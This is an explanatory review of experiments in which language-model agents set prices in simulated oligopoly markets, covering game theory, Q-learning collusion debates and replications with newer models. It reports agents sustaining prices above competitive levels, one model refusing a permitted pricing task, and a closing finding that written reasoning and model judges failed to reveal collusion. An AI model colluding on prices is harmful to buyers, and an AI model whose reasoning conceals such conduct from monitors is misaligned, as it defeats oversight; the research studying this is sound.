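# Language-model agents as competing firms in repeated pricing and quantity games

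## What game are the agents playing, and what does theory predict?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and write replies to users. Firms have begun to let these models make decisions, including pricing decisions. Economists and computer scientists study the consequences in small simulated markets, where a language model runs each firm and the firms compete for the same buyers over many rounds. Oligopoly theory, which deals with markets of a few sellers, gives two benchmarks for the results: the price that independent sellers would reach and the price that a cartel would choose.

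A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an ordinary program has to keep track of the game. Each round, the program sends every firm's model a text prompt, reads a price or quantity from the reply, calculates each firm's sales, and writes the outcome into the next round's prompt. In Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the prompt makes the model the pricing manager of one of four firms, with the goal of maximising cumulative profit over the long run. It includes the cost of making a unit, the range of allowed prices, and the fact that the game will last an unknown number of rounds, followed by a table of the last 20 rounds with all four prices and the firm's own sales and profit. The model must reply with a price, a plan and an "insight", with the plan and insight limited to 40 words each. These two notes are returned to the model in the next round, and together with the table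 they are its only memory. Lee's design is a trimmed version of the one in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In both studies, the agents never see the formula that turns prices into sales, and they can communicate only through their prices.

### Choosing prices and choosing quantities

In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices, and buyers decide how much each firm sells. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and total output determines the price. A single round of either game is called the stage game. A firm's best response is the choice that maximises its own profit given what its rivals do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every firm is playing its best response. The joint-monopoly choice is what a single owner of all the firms would choose.

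The Cournot case with a straight-line demand curve shows how these ideas fit together, because the algebra is short. Let the price be P = A − BQ, where Q is the total output of n firms and each unit costs c to make. If a firm's rivals together produce R, its best response is to produce (A − c − BR)/(2B). Every firm satisfies this at once when each produces

(A − c) / (B(n + 1)),

which gives a price of (A + nc)/(n + 1). A single owner would produce (A − c)/(2B) in total, or (A − c)/(2Bn) per firm, and the price would be (A + c)/2. With A = 100, B = 1, c = 10 and two firms, the Nash outcome is 30 units each at a price of 40, for a profit of 900 per firm. Under joint monopoly each firm makes 22.5 units, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. In a quantity game, then, the "high" outcome shows up as low output. (With two products, firms can also hold output down by each leaving one product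 to the other.)

### The market most of the experiments use

The standard pricing experiment uses logit demand, a formula in which buyers split smoothly between the products and buying nothing, according to price and quality. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the version that later researchers took over. If firm i charges pᵢ, its sales are

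qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp(a₀/μ) + Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ)],

where the sum runs over all the firms, and its profit is

πᵢ = (pᵢ − c) × qᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the quality of the product, c is the marginal cost, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become perfect substitutes. The usual values are a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25. Fish and colleagues multiply the quantities by 100 because they reasoned that 80.4 units sold would be more natural for a language model to interpret than 0.804. The profits below use the same scale.

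A firm that maximizes its own profit sets its price so that p − c = μ/(1 − q), where q is its share of buyers, between 0 and 1. Its margin rises with its share because fewer buyers are left to win with a lower price. In a duopoly, both firms satisfy this condition at the Nash price of 1.473, where each serves 47 percent of buyers and earns 22.29. A joint owner of both firms loses only the buyers who leave the market altogether, so the condition becomes p − c = μ/q₀, where q₀ is the share who buy nothing. This gives a price of 1.925, at which 27 percent of buyers stay away and each firm earns 33.75. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports the same prices and profits and calculates that perfect collusion raises profit by 51 percent. The Nash price is already well above cost because the products are not identical and each firm has some customers who prefer it.

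If one firm charges 1.925, the other's best response is about 1.66. At that price it takes 62 percent of buyers and earns 41.17 for the round, while the firm that held its price earns about 20.07, less than it would earn at the Nash price. Cutting further, to 1.473, would earn the undercutting firm only 36.79 and leave its rival with 11.80. If the firms took turns responding to each other and considered only the current round, prices would fall from 1.925 to 1.66, 1.55, 1.51 and so on until they settled at 1.473. The game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma because both firms prefer high prices to low ones, but each prefers to be the one that undercuts.

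### What repetition changes

Theory predicts the Nash price in the stage game. But the agents play the same market many times and can see their rivals' past choices, so if one firm cuts its price, the others may retaliate in later rounds.

The simplest way to model that answer is the grim trigger. Each firm charges the joint-monopoly price as long as everyone has done so, and after any deviation charges the Nash price for ever. Whether this holds together depends on the discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1 that says how much a firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. Write πᴹ for the joint-monopoly profit, πᴺ for the Nash profit and πᴰ for the profit from the best one-round cut. Holding the price for ever is worth πᴹ/(1 − δ). Cutting is worth πᴰ now and πᴺ in every later round, or πᴰ + δπᴺ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

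δ ≥ (πᴰ − πᴹ) / (πᴰ − πᴺ).

In the duopoly, the threshold discount factor is (41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues give "about 40 percent" for the same market. At the discount factor of 0.95 that they use, holding the high price is worth 675 and cutting it is worth about 465. At 0.3, cutting is worth more, 50.7 against 48.2. The linear Cournot duopoly with the numbers above has a threshold of 0.53.

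The threshold also depends on which price cuts a firm can make. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive their hypotheses about language-model agents from a grim-trigger model with linear demand, in which a firm can charge only the collusive target or the Nash price. The same restriction lowers the threshold in the logit duopoly to about 0.21, because the only available cut is to the Nash price, which is deeper than the most profitable cut and earns 36.79.

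The threat of a price war is believable because Nash pricing is itself an equilibrium, so neither firm gains by changing its price alone once the war has started. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove a general version for firms that remember only the previous round. They show that grim trigger is an equilibrium even after a deviation, provided the firms are patient enough. What they call naive collusion, where a firm charges the high price whatever its rival does, is generally not an equilibrium, because the rival could undercut every round without being punished. Two markets can therefore show identical prices for hundreds of rounds even though a profit-seeking entrant would have reason to undercut in only one of them.

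The high price is harder to sustain when there are more firms. The figures below follow from the formulas above, with the standard parameters and with quantities scaled by 100.

| Firms | Nash price | Joint-monopoly price | Nash profit per firm | Joint-monopoly profit per firm | Best one-round cut | Profit from that cut | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22.29 | 33.75 | 1.66 | 41.2 | 0.39 |
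| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 12.02 | 25.00 | 1.62 | 37.4 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 8.15 | 20.11 | 1.61 | 35.5 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 6.15 | 16.94 | 1.59 | 34.3 | 0.62 |

As more firms enter, the Nash price falls. The joint-monopoly price rises, because each extra product makes buyers more likely to stay in the market and a single owner can charge for that. Each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks with every entrant, but a lone undercutter can still take more than half of all buyers. In Lee's four-firm example, a firm that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 raises its profit from 20 to 34 and reduces each rival's to 8. With five firms, the best cut doubles the cutter's profit for that round. A discount factor of 0.95 is still well above every threshold in the table.

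Grim trigger is only one of many strategies that work. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, virtually any feasible average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the logit duopoly, sufficiently patient firms can therefore sustain the joint-monopoly price or any common price between it and the Nash price. Charging the Nash price every round is an equilibrium at any level of patience.

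That generality limits the theorem's use for forecasting. It establishes which outcomes firms could sustain, but not which one to expect or how firms that cannot talk would come to share the expectations that a particular outcome requires. The theorem also requires an open-ended game. If everyone knew which round was the last, firms could undercut in that round without being punished later. The threat of punishment in the last round would then no longer deter undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. This is why Lee's prompt includes a line about an unknown number of rounds.

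When language-model agents charge 1.80 in a duopoly, they have departed from the equilibrium of the stage game, but they may be playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. Economists call such a price supracompetitive, meaning only that it is above the Nash level. Tacit collusion is a stronger claim, which prices alone do not establish. It means that firms keep prices high without communicating because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut.

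### Scoring the outcome

Researchers usually report results on a scale that allows comparison between markets. The profit index is

(average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − Nash profit),

so that 0 is the Nash outcome and 1 is joint monopoly. The price index is the same ratio computed on prices.

The profit index and the price index can differ considerably. Profit is nearly flat around the joint-monopoly price, so firms collect most of the gain well before prices reach that level. In the duopoly, a common price of 1.70 is halfway between the benchmarks and brings 71 percent of the extra profit. More seriously, profit falls again once prices pass the joint-monopoly level. The profit index is 0.42 both when four firms all charge 1.55 and when they all charge 2.50, but the price index is 0.30 in the first case and 1.62 in the second. If all four charge 3.00, so many buyers leave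 that the profit index is −0.40, and a reader who saw only that figure would infer a fierce price war. Lee reports both indices for this reason. The price index can also mislead, since an average can hide one firm pricing high while another undercuts it and takes the sales.

### The Q-learning experiments and the argument over them

The market and the profit index both come from research on an older kind of software. Q-learning is a trial-and-error algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action from its payoffs. In the baseline experiment of Calvano and colleagues, each of two firms can charge 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the joint-monopoly price, and remembers the pair of prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs, so the algorithm keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period it revises one entry:

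new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation),

where α sets how quickly new experience displaces old. At first the algorithm picks prices at random. Over time it experiments less and more often picks the price with the highest estimate.

Such learning is slow. Each session ran until neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took from about 400,000 to several million periods. At the end of the sessions, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the full range of learning settings. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

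Waltman and Kaymak had already reported a similar result for quantities in 2008, when they found that Q-learners in a Cournot market produced less than the Nash quantity. But Calvano and colleagues point out that output was even lower when the algorithms had no memory or considered only current profit. Such algorithms cannot be deterring one another, so it is more likely that they had failed to learn what was most profitable for them.

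Calvano and colleagues therefore set out to show that their own algorithms were doing something else. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, slightly below the grim-trigger threshold, the profit index fell to 0.16, of which the coarse price grid alone could account for up to 0.12. They also forced one firm to undercut for a single period after learning had finished. The other firm cut its price in response, both prices stayed low for a while, and in most cases they returned to their old levels within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. After a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut before recovering, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to the old prices. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude in the full sense of the word.

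Critics answered that poor exploration could produce similar prices. Abada and Lambin (2020) studied algorithms that trade stored electricity and argued that seeming collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than from excessive sophistication. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes then found high prices among Q-learners without memory, which cannot punish one another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied by separating "genuine" collusion, which rests on punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms miss a chance to earn more. They traced the memoryless result to starting the algorithms with estimates set far too high. When the algorithms experimented at random instead, those without memory priced at most one step above the lowest feasible price over cost, and prices rose only when the algorithms had both memory and patience. This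 is a good answer to Asker and his co-authors, but it leaves open whether the patient algorithms with memory actually deter their rivals from cutting prices.

Den Boer and colleagues challenged the forced-cut test by showing that strategies with no reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the same dip and recovery in prices. They also reduced the game to two prices, the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price, which leaves only 256 pairs of strategies, few enough to check every one. Of 1,000 simulations, 41 percent ended in an equilibrium with a forgiving kind of punishment, 2.4 percent ended in grim trigger, and about 53 percent ended in strategies that were not an equilibrium.

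Chica and colleagues later proved a result that supports the sceptical account. Q-learning firms whose estimates all start at zero can, with positive probability, lock in a high price because they never tried undercutting and so never learned that it is profitable. They can lock in the competitive price in the same way, so the outcome depends on luck during experimentation. The theorem does not rule out the other account, since Chica and colleagues also describe estimates under which the firms would play grim trigger.

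The most thorough test so far is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026), which trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, stopped the learning and examined the strategies exactly. Prices were again high, with an average price index of 0.67, and the dip and recovery also appeared. A forced one-period price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But a forced price increase set off the same reaction as a cut. In nine out of ten pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same resting prices (or the same cycle of prices), so the return to high prices would have followed any disturbance. An agent that followed the best possible plan against its partner, rather than cutting once and returning to its old strategy, raised its discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. When agents were matched with partners from other training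 runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in equilibrium along the observed path, with an average loss from imperfect play of only 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference from their own figures to the earlier test, which they read as checking only one-step deviations. Their training also differed somewhat from the original. When they used the original stopping rule, the gain from exploiting a Q-learner fell to 10.4 percent, but this rerun covered only five pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even a gain of that size would mean that the Q-learner does not deter a capable rival. The evidence now favours the view that these Q-learners reliably reach high prices but deter only simple deviations.

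*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, instead treats the learned strategies as an implicit system of punishments and proposes to restore competition by detecting and dismantling that system. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, this market has little of that system to dismantle, and separating agents that trained together would do more to restore competition, at least until they learned to coordinate again. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) raises the more basic objection that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. A language model can run a firm without such training, and Fish and colleagues put one into the same market for 300 periods.

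## Do language-model agents charge more than the equilibrium price?

Language-model agents charged more than the equilibrium price in the experiment that started this line of research. Fish and colleagues ran it in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and have extended the work several times since, most recently in August 2026. Q-learning is impractical for firms because it requires long training, whereas a language model's owner can instruct it in ordinary English. The researchers wanted to know whether high prices could arise without that training.

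Before letting two firms compete, Fish and colleagues tested whether each of five models could price sensibly as the only seller in a market, in three runs of 300 periods. With the standard parameters, a lone seller does best at a price of about 1.80. GPT-4 settled close to the best price in all three runs, and after the first 100 periods it earned 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of the periods. No other model settled near the best price in any run. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price each time, GPT-3.5 settled on a price in only one run, and Llama 2 Chat 13B could not keep to the required answer format. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once citing the risk of taking advantage of consumers. The test matters because a model that cannot find the best price when it is alone might overcharge against a rival out of incompetence.

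### One round of the market

Each firm's prompt opens with the task, which is to help a user set a suitable price, and with the "TOP PRIORITY" of maximising the user's profit in the long run. It then gives the cost of making a unit and a price above which no customer would buy, followed by the agent's plans and insights from the previous round, in two short files. The last information is a record of up to 100 past rounds, with both firms' prices and the firm's own sales and profit.

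The prompt ends with a form where the model enters its observations, then new text for the two files, then a price as a bare number. The new files overwrite the old ones, so a lesson from more than 100 rounds ago lasts only if the agent keeps copying it into the new files.

The agents never see the demand formula or their rival's sales or profit. The prompt mentions a competitor but does not state that it is a computer program or that it runs the same model. It also omits the number of rounds, so the agents have no known final round from which to reason backwards. It does not suggest cooperating, punishing price cuts or avoiding price wars.

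Fish and colleagues print a sample prompt from the tenth round of one market, in which the opening paragraph differed slightly from those in the main experiment. The cost was 1 and the stated ceiling was 4.51. The agent had this record in front of it:

| Round | Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.19 | 21.19 |
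| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.78 | 48.60 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.53 | 24.76 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |

The two firms began far apart, but by round 8 they were charging the same price and each earning almost the joint-monopoly profit of 33.75. The agent wrote in its insights file that "Setting the price slightly below the competitor's yields the highest profits", and it planned to stay 0.25 to 0.50 below. Undercutting would have raised profit in the short run. Against a rival charging 1.80, the best price for a single round is about 1.61, which earns 36.4. Nine rounds of one market are too few to show where prices ended up, but they show that two such agents can quickly reach a high common price and that an agent charging it may still plan to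 undercut.

GPT-4 set prices better when it could reread its two files. In a further test with a single seller, it found the best price in all 12 runs when it received both files back each round. When the program erased both files between rounds, GPT-4 found the best price in only 6 of 12 runs, although it still had the full record of prices and profits. Erasing only the insights made no difference, and erasing only the plans reduced the count to 11.

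### Two ways of wording the same goal

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the opening paragraph (P1 and P2). Both begin with the same statement of the task and the long-run profit goal, and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 then repeats the goal and adds that the agent should "not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allows "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and states that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also tells the agent to commit to a strategy only once it is confident that the strategy earns the most. A merchant who did not intend to fix prices could write either version.

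Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets in which both firms used P1 and 21 in which both used P2. Each market lasted 300 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 50. Because a language model may react to the size of the numbers it reads, they set the cost at 1 in a third of the markets, 3.2 in another third and 10 in the rest, and scaled all prices to match. They then divided the prices by the same scaling factors, so the figures below are comparable with the Nash price of 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price of 1.925.

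### What the firms charged

Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. Firms with P2 charged 1.69 on average, about 15 percent more than the Nash price and nearly halfway from it to the joint-monopoly price (a price index of 0.48). Each earned 28.6 per round, a profit index of 0.55. Two firms that charged 1.69 in every round would have earned about 30 each. The P2 firms probably earned less because their prices differed from each other and changed from round to round.

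Firms with P1 charged substantially more than firms with P2, and in some markets they went above the joint-monopoly price. If the wording made no difference, a price gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in 100,000 experiments. That calculation uses only one firm from each market because two firms that react to each other are not independent observations. Total profit under P1 was close to the joint-monopoly maximum. It was also higher than under P2, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p < 0.05), as one would expect when some firms charge more than the price that maximizes total profit.

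A cartel that knew the demand curve would not price above the monopoly level, but some agents do. In round 126 of one P1 market, an agent wrote a plan to stay in "the optimal $2.32-$2.33 range". If both firms charged 2.32, each would earn about 23.6, only slightly more than the 22.29 it would earn at the Nash price. Either firm could then more than double its profit for the round by cutting its price to about 1.76. An agent that regards 2.32 as optimal has probably not tried enough other prices.

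In their paper's title, Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, to mean high prices that learning algorithms produce without any human designing them to. The duopoly results establish collusion in that sense, but are not enough to establish tacit collusion, which depends on the threat of punishment. Fish and colleagues looked for that threat separately, by analysing the agents' written plans and replacing some of those plans with new ones.

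### Why the wording matters

The gap between P1 and P2 may arise because P2 includes the fact that lower prices sell more. This information might lead agents to undercut more, when they might otherwise never try. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found that Q-learners price differently when they have information about how demand responds to price.

Fish and colleagues gave new agents either P1 or P2, with no market history or notes, and asked whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more sales. Agents with P1 answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials, as did agents with P2. GPT-4 had presumably learned this from its training data, so the sentence in P2 gave it no new information.

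The gap more likely comes from what each prompt emphasizes. A language model can answer a direct question about a fact without using that fact when choosing a price. A prompt that mentions undercutting makes the agent more likely to consider it, and a warning against harming profitability makes the agent more likely to leave a profitable price alone. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the effect as a change in the strategic frame through which the agents interpret the market. Garra also found a gap in the same direction with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, although at lower prices.

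The comparison between P1 and P2 cannot show which phrase causes the difference in prices, because the prompts differ in the sentence about sales, the permission to take risks, and the advice about when to commit to a strategy. Any of these could lead an agent to try lower prices. P2 might also lead to lower prices because its agents experiment more and so discover that undercutting is profitable.

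A related experiment on auctions isolates the effect of emphasis better. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. In the equilibrium of a single auction, both bid the item's full value and earn nothing. One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits when the agent wins. The other included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. The prompts were otherwise identical, and both reminders are true under either, as Fish and colleagues stressed when they presented the results in April 2025. Agents with the reminder about payments often bid well below the item's value and earned 11.5 percent of that value on average. Agents with the reminder about winning bid close to the full value and earned 0.6 percent. The experiment was small, with 12 runs per prompt, and an auction differs from price competition,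 but the results show that a change of emphasis alone can move such agents towards or away from the equilibrium.

This makes the prompts hard to police. A regulator who read P1 would find an ordinary instruction to maximise profit and no mention of rivals. Questioning the model would not help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, the answer was no.

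### Noise, unequal products and mixed prompts

The main experiment is unusually tidy, with steady demand, identical firms and identical instructions. Fish and colleagues relaxed each of these conditions in turn.

To make demand unpredictable, they varied the appeal of buying nothing, a₀ in the demand formula, at random among −0.05, 0 and 0.05 each round. They also added a sentence to both prompts warning that the same price might earn different profits on different days. In another 21 markets for each prompt, prices were again above the Nash level with both prompts, and higher with P1.

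This was a mild test. At the joint-monopoly price, a firm that normally sells 36.5 units would sell between 34.4 and 38.4, a change of 5 or 6 percent. More importantly, the agents could still see each other's prices in the record, so they could tell a weak market from a rival's price cut. In theory, random demand threatens collusion mainly when firms cannot observe their rivals' prices and so cannot tell why they lost sales.

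To test unequal products, the researchers raised the quality of one firm's product from 2 to 2.75 and left the other at 2. The Nash prices are then about 1.86 for the better product and 1.34 for the other, so the stronger firm would be expected to charge more even in a fully competitive market. It did charge more, and it earned more. But each firm also charged more than its own Nash price, under both P1 and P2. Prices were again higher with P1, though with only 12 markets for each prompt the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). High prices therefore did not depend on the firms being identical, which might have made it easy for them to settle on the same price.

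The last variation paired a P1 firm with a P2 firm. This is closer to the case where two sellers buy the same model and each writes its own instructions. Both firms still charged more than the Nash price. The P1 firm charged more than the P2 firm but earned less, because the P2 firm took a larger share of the buyers while benefiting from the P1 firm's high price. The P1 firm responded somewhat to its rival, since it charged less than P1 firms did when they faced each other.

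The P1 agents persistently earned less than their P2 rivals, which charged lower prices but had the same model, information and long-run goal. The P1 agents lowered their prices only part of the way to their rivals' level. This does not show that a seller should prefer P2, or that competition between sellers would drive out prompts like P1. The experiment compares the profits of two firms in the same market, whereas a seller choosing a prompt would want to know how its own profit changes when it switches and its rival does not. A firm can earn less than its rival and still earn more than it would in a market where both undercut.

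### What the experiment leaves open

All of these pricing runs use one kind of market, in which there are two firms, costs never change, no firm enters or leaves, and buyers respond to prices according to a single smooth formula. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out many complexities of real markets and that they studied only one length of game. An average over rounds 251 to 300 doesn't show whether prices would have stayed at that level for another thousand rounds.

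The price ceiling in the prompt is a less obvious limitation. Fish and colleagues included it to discourage the model from trying absurdly high prices. It is only a sentence in the prompt, and it puts the ceiling at 4.51, which is 2.34 times the joint-monopoly price. They drew that multiple at random from between 1.5 and 2.5. The ceiling is very nearly accurate, since a firm that charged 4.51 would sell practically nothing. It is also fairly realistic, because commercial pricing tools let sellers set maximum prices.

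But the ceiling may influence where prices begin. In the first round an agent has no sales data, and the only two numbers it has about the market are its cost and the ceiling. In a second sample prompt that Fish and colleagues print, the rival's opening price was 2.76, halfway between the cost of 1 and the ceiling of 4.51. One opening price is weak evidence, but agents that start well above the joint-monopoly price and then lower their prices could stop too early. They would then look much like agents that had raised their prices from the Nash price and learned to cooperate. Since the multiple was the same in all the markets, the experiment cannot show whether a lower ceiling would have led to lower final prices.

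The format of the task may also matter. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) treat the design of Fish and colleagues as one of several ways to have a language model set prices. They find that the outcome also depends on how the program presents past rounds and on the form in which the agent must answer. The high prices are therefore a result for GPT-4 when it sees a raw record of both firms' prices and makes a new decision every round, and the same model could behave differently in another arrangement.

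Finally, prices were also well above the Nash level with a newer model. Fish and colleagues reran the P1 markets in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, released two years after the original experiment, and the average price was 1.79. The rerun helps test whether GPT-4 charged too much because it reasoned poorly about competition, in which case a more capable model would compete harder.

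## Has the finding been reproduced with other and newer models?

Most of the other models tested in the two-firm logit market also charged more than the Nash price, as GPT-5.2 did in the February 2026 rerun by Fish and colleagues, but some did not. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models from three companies. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper that calls for compulsory testing of such agents, relies mainly on a small open model from the DeepSeek family. The main contrary result is in *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, for which Bagaria, Wai and colleagues at Keystone, a consultancy, ran markets for 3,000 rounds and saw prices fall to the Nash level.

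In every market below, both firms ran the same model. The last column shows how well the model priced as the only seller.

| Source | Model | Markets | Rounds | Price index | Profit index | Alone in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 21 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.43 | not reported |
| *EconEvals* | GPT-4o | 21 | 300 | 0.71 | not reported | best price in 3 of 3 runs |
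| | GPT-4.1 | 12 | 300 | 0.32 | not reported | 3 of 3 |
| | GPT-5 | 21 | 300 | 0.04 | not reported | 3 of 3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 300 | 0.42 | not reported | 3 of 3 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 | 300 | 0.14 | not reported | 3 of 3 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 300 | 0.46 | not reported | 2 of 3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 300 | 0.29 | not reported | 0 of 3 |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | 300 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% of maximum profit |
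| | GPT-5.4 | 20 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.20 | not reported |
| Bagaria and colleagues | o3-mini | 8 | 3,000 | about 0 after 500–700 rounds | not reported | best price in all runs |
| | GPT-4o | 8 | 3,000 | falls more slowly, not always to 0 | not reported | best price in 33% of runs |

### High prices without high profits

The GPT-5.2 rerun, which used the P1 prompt, is the closest to the original design. Fish and colleagues ran seven markets at each of the three price scales and set the model's reasoning effort to "high", which lets it reason more before it answers. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit per firm was 27.19.

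If both firms had steadily charged the average of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89 rather than 0.43. Unequal prices can account for some of the difference. If one firm charges 2.10 and the other 1.50, their average price is 1.80 but their average profit is 24.5, because most buyers go to the cheaper firm, which makes little on each sale. Prices far above the joint-monopoly level would also reduce profit.

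The medians suggest that a minority of markets went wrong in one of these ways. The median price was 1.72, below the average, and the median profit was 29.19, above the average. A few markets with very high prices and poor profits would produce that pattern. The two indices are much closer together when calculated from the medians, at 0.55 for price and 0.60 for profit.

GPT-5.2 reproduced the high prices but not the near-monopoly profits that GPT-4 earned with the same prompt. Its firms earned slightly less than GPT-4 firms had with P2, although buyers paid about a fifth more than the Nash price. Fish and colleagues did not run P2 with GPT-5.2, so the experiment cannot show whether the prompt's wording affects the newer model as much.

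### Seven models with the same instructions

*EconEvals* gives a cleaner comparison between models because all seven received the same prompt. Within each company's range, newer models priced closer to the Nash level. The average fell most at OpenAI, from 0.71 with GPT-4o to 0.04 with GPT-5. GPT-5's results also varied less between markets, with a standard deviation of 0.06 against 0.27 for GPT-4o, so its low average reflects consistently low prices.

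These figures are slightly imprecise because, before averaging, the researchers count any market below the Nash price as 0 and any market above the joint-monopoly price as 1. A model that priced above and below the Nash price equally often would score above 0, so GPT-5's 0.04 is compatible with ordinary competition. The scores also don't show whether a model priced above the joint-monopoly level, as GPT-4 did with P1.

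Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is harder to interpret because the model failed the single-seller test in all three runs. A model passes this strict test only if nearly all its prices in the last 100 rounds are within 5 percent of the best price. In another single-seller task in the same study, where demand shifted over time, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 87.5 percent of the maximum profit, about as much as GPT-5. Gemini may have failed the stricter test because it kept experimenting.

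GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5, had a price index of 0.70, although these scores alone would suggest that it would compete hard as well. The researchers note that GPT-5 ran at its default "medium" reasoning effort and with a different architecture. The GPT-5 agents used software tools to look up the full record of past rounds and their notes from any earlier round, whereas the original agents saw 100 rounds and only their latest notes.

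The prompts differed too. The *EconEvals* prompt tells the model that it is "critical" to explore all options thoroughly and that settling on the wrong price would be costly. Its instructions to maximize profit leave out "in the long run" and P1's warning against undermining profitability. GPT-4 charged less with P2, which also advises against settling too early. The wording could therefore explain part of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but so could the reasoning effort or the model itself.

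### Agents that start near the Nash price

The original GPT-4 agents might have started high and stopped cutting prices too soon because their price ceiling was so far above the joint-monopoly price. The position paper's design largely removes that possibility. Its prompt opens with an invented first round in which both firms charged within 0.05 of the Nash price, and it sets the ceiling at 2.89, which is 1.5 times the joint-monopoly price, compared with 2.34 times in the original study.

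The main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The agents see the record of past rounds but keep no plans or insights. Across 20 runs, the price averaged 1.669 (95 percent confidence interval ±0.070), so prices rose from their starting point. This average covers all 300 rounds rather than the last 50, so it would understate the final price if prices were still climbing. Random shocks to demand made little difference, with profit indices between 0.45 and 0.55.

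This is good evidence that prices can end up high without starting high, but weaker evidence that the agents were cooperating. The same model priced poorly when it had no rival, so it may have overcharged in the duopoly by mistake. As a lone seller told to maximise profit, it charged 2.14 on average and earned 72 percent of the maximum profit. When told to maximise demand instead, it charged 1.92 and earned 88 percent, although the margins of error overlap. When the researchers replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters, the duopoly price rose to 2.83, close to the ceiling, and the profit index fell to −1.31.

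The small model also responded strangely to instructions about collusion. Telling it to collude raised the price to 1.78 and the profit index to 0.61. But telling it to avoid collusion raised the price further, to 1.90, and cut the profit index to 0.19, which left both buyers and firms worse off. GPT-5.4 responded more sensibly. It charged 1.554 with the ordinary profit prompt, which is only just above the Nash price after allowing for the margin of error, and 1.474 when told to avoid collusion. The small model's reaction is therefore a poor guide to how stronger models would respond.

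The model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to whether it is colluding. The researchers added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it reasoned, and varying the pattern's strength and direction moved the profit index between 0.01 and 0.78. Yet a language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent throughout. Judgements from a panel of seven models did not track the change in prices either.

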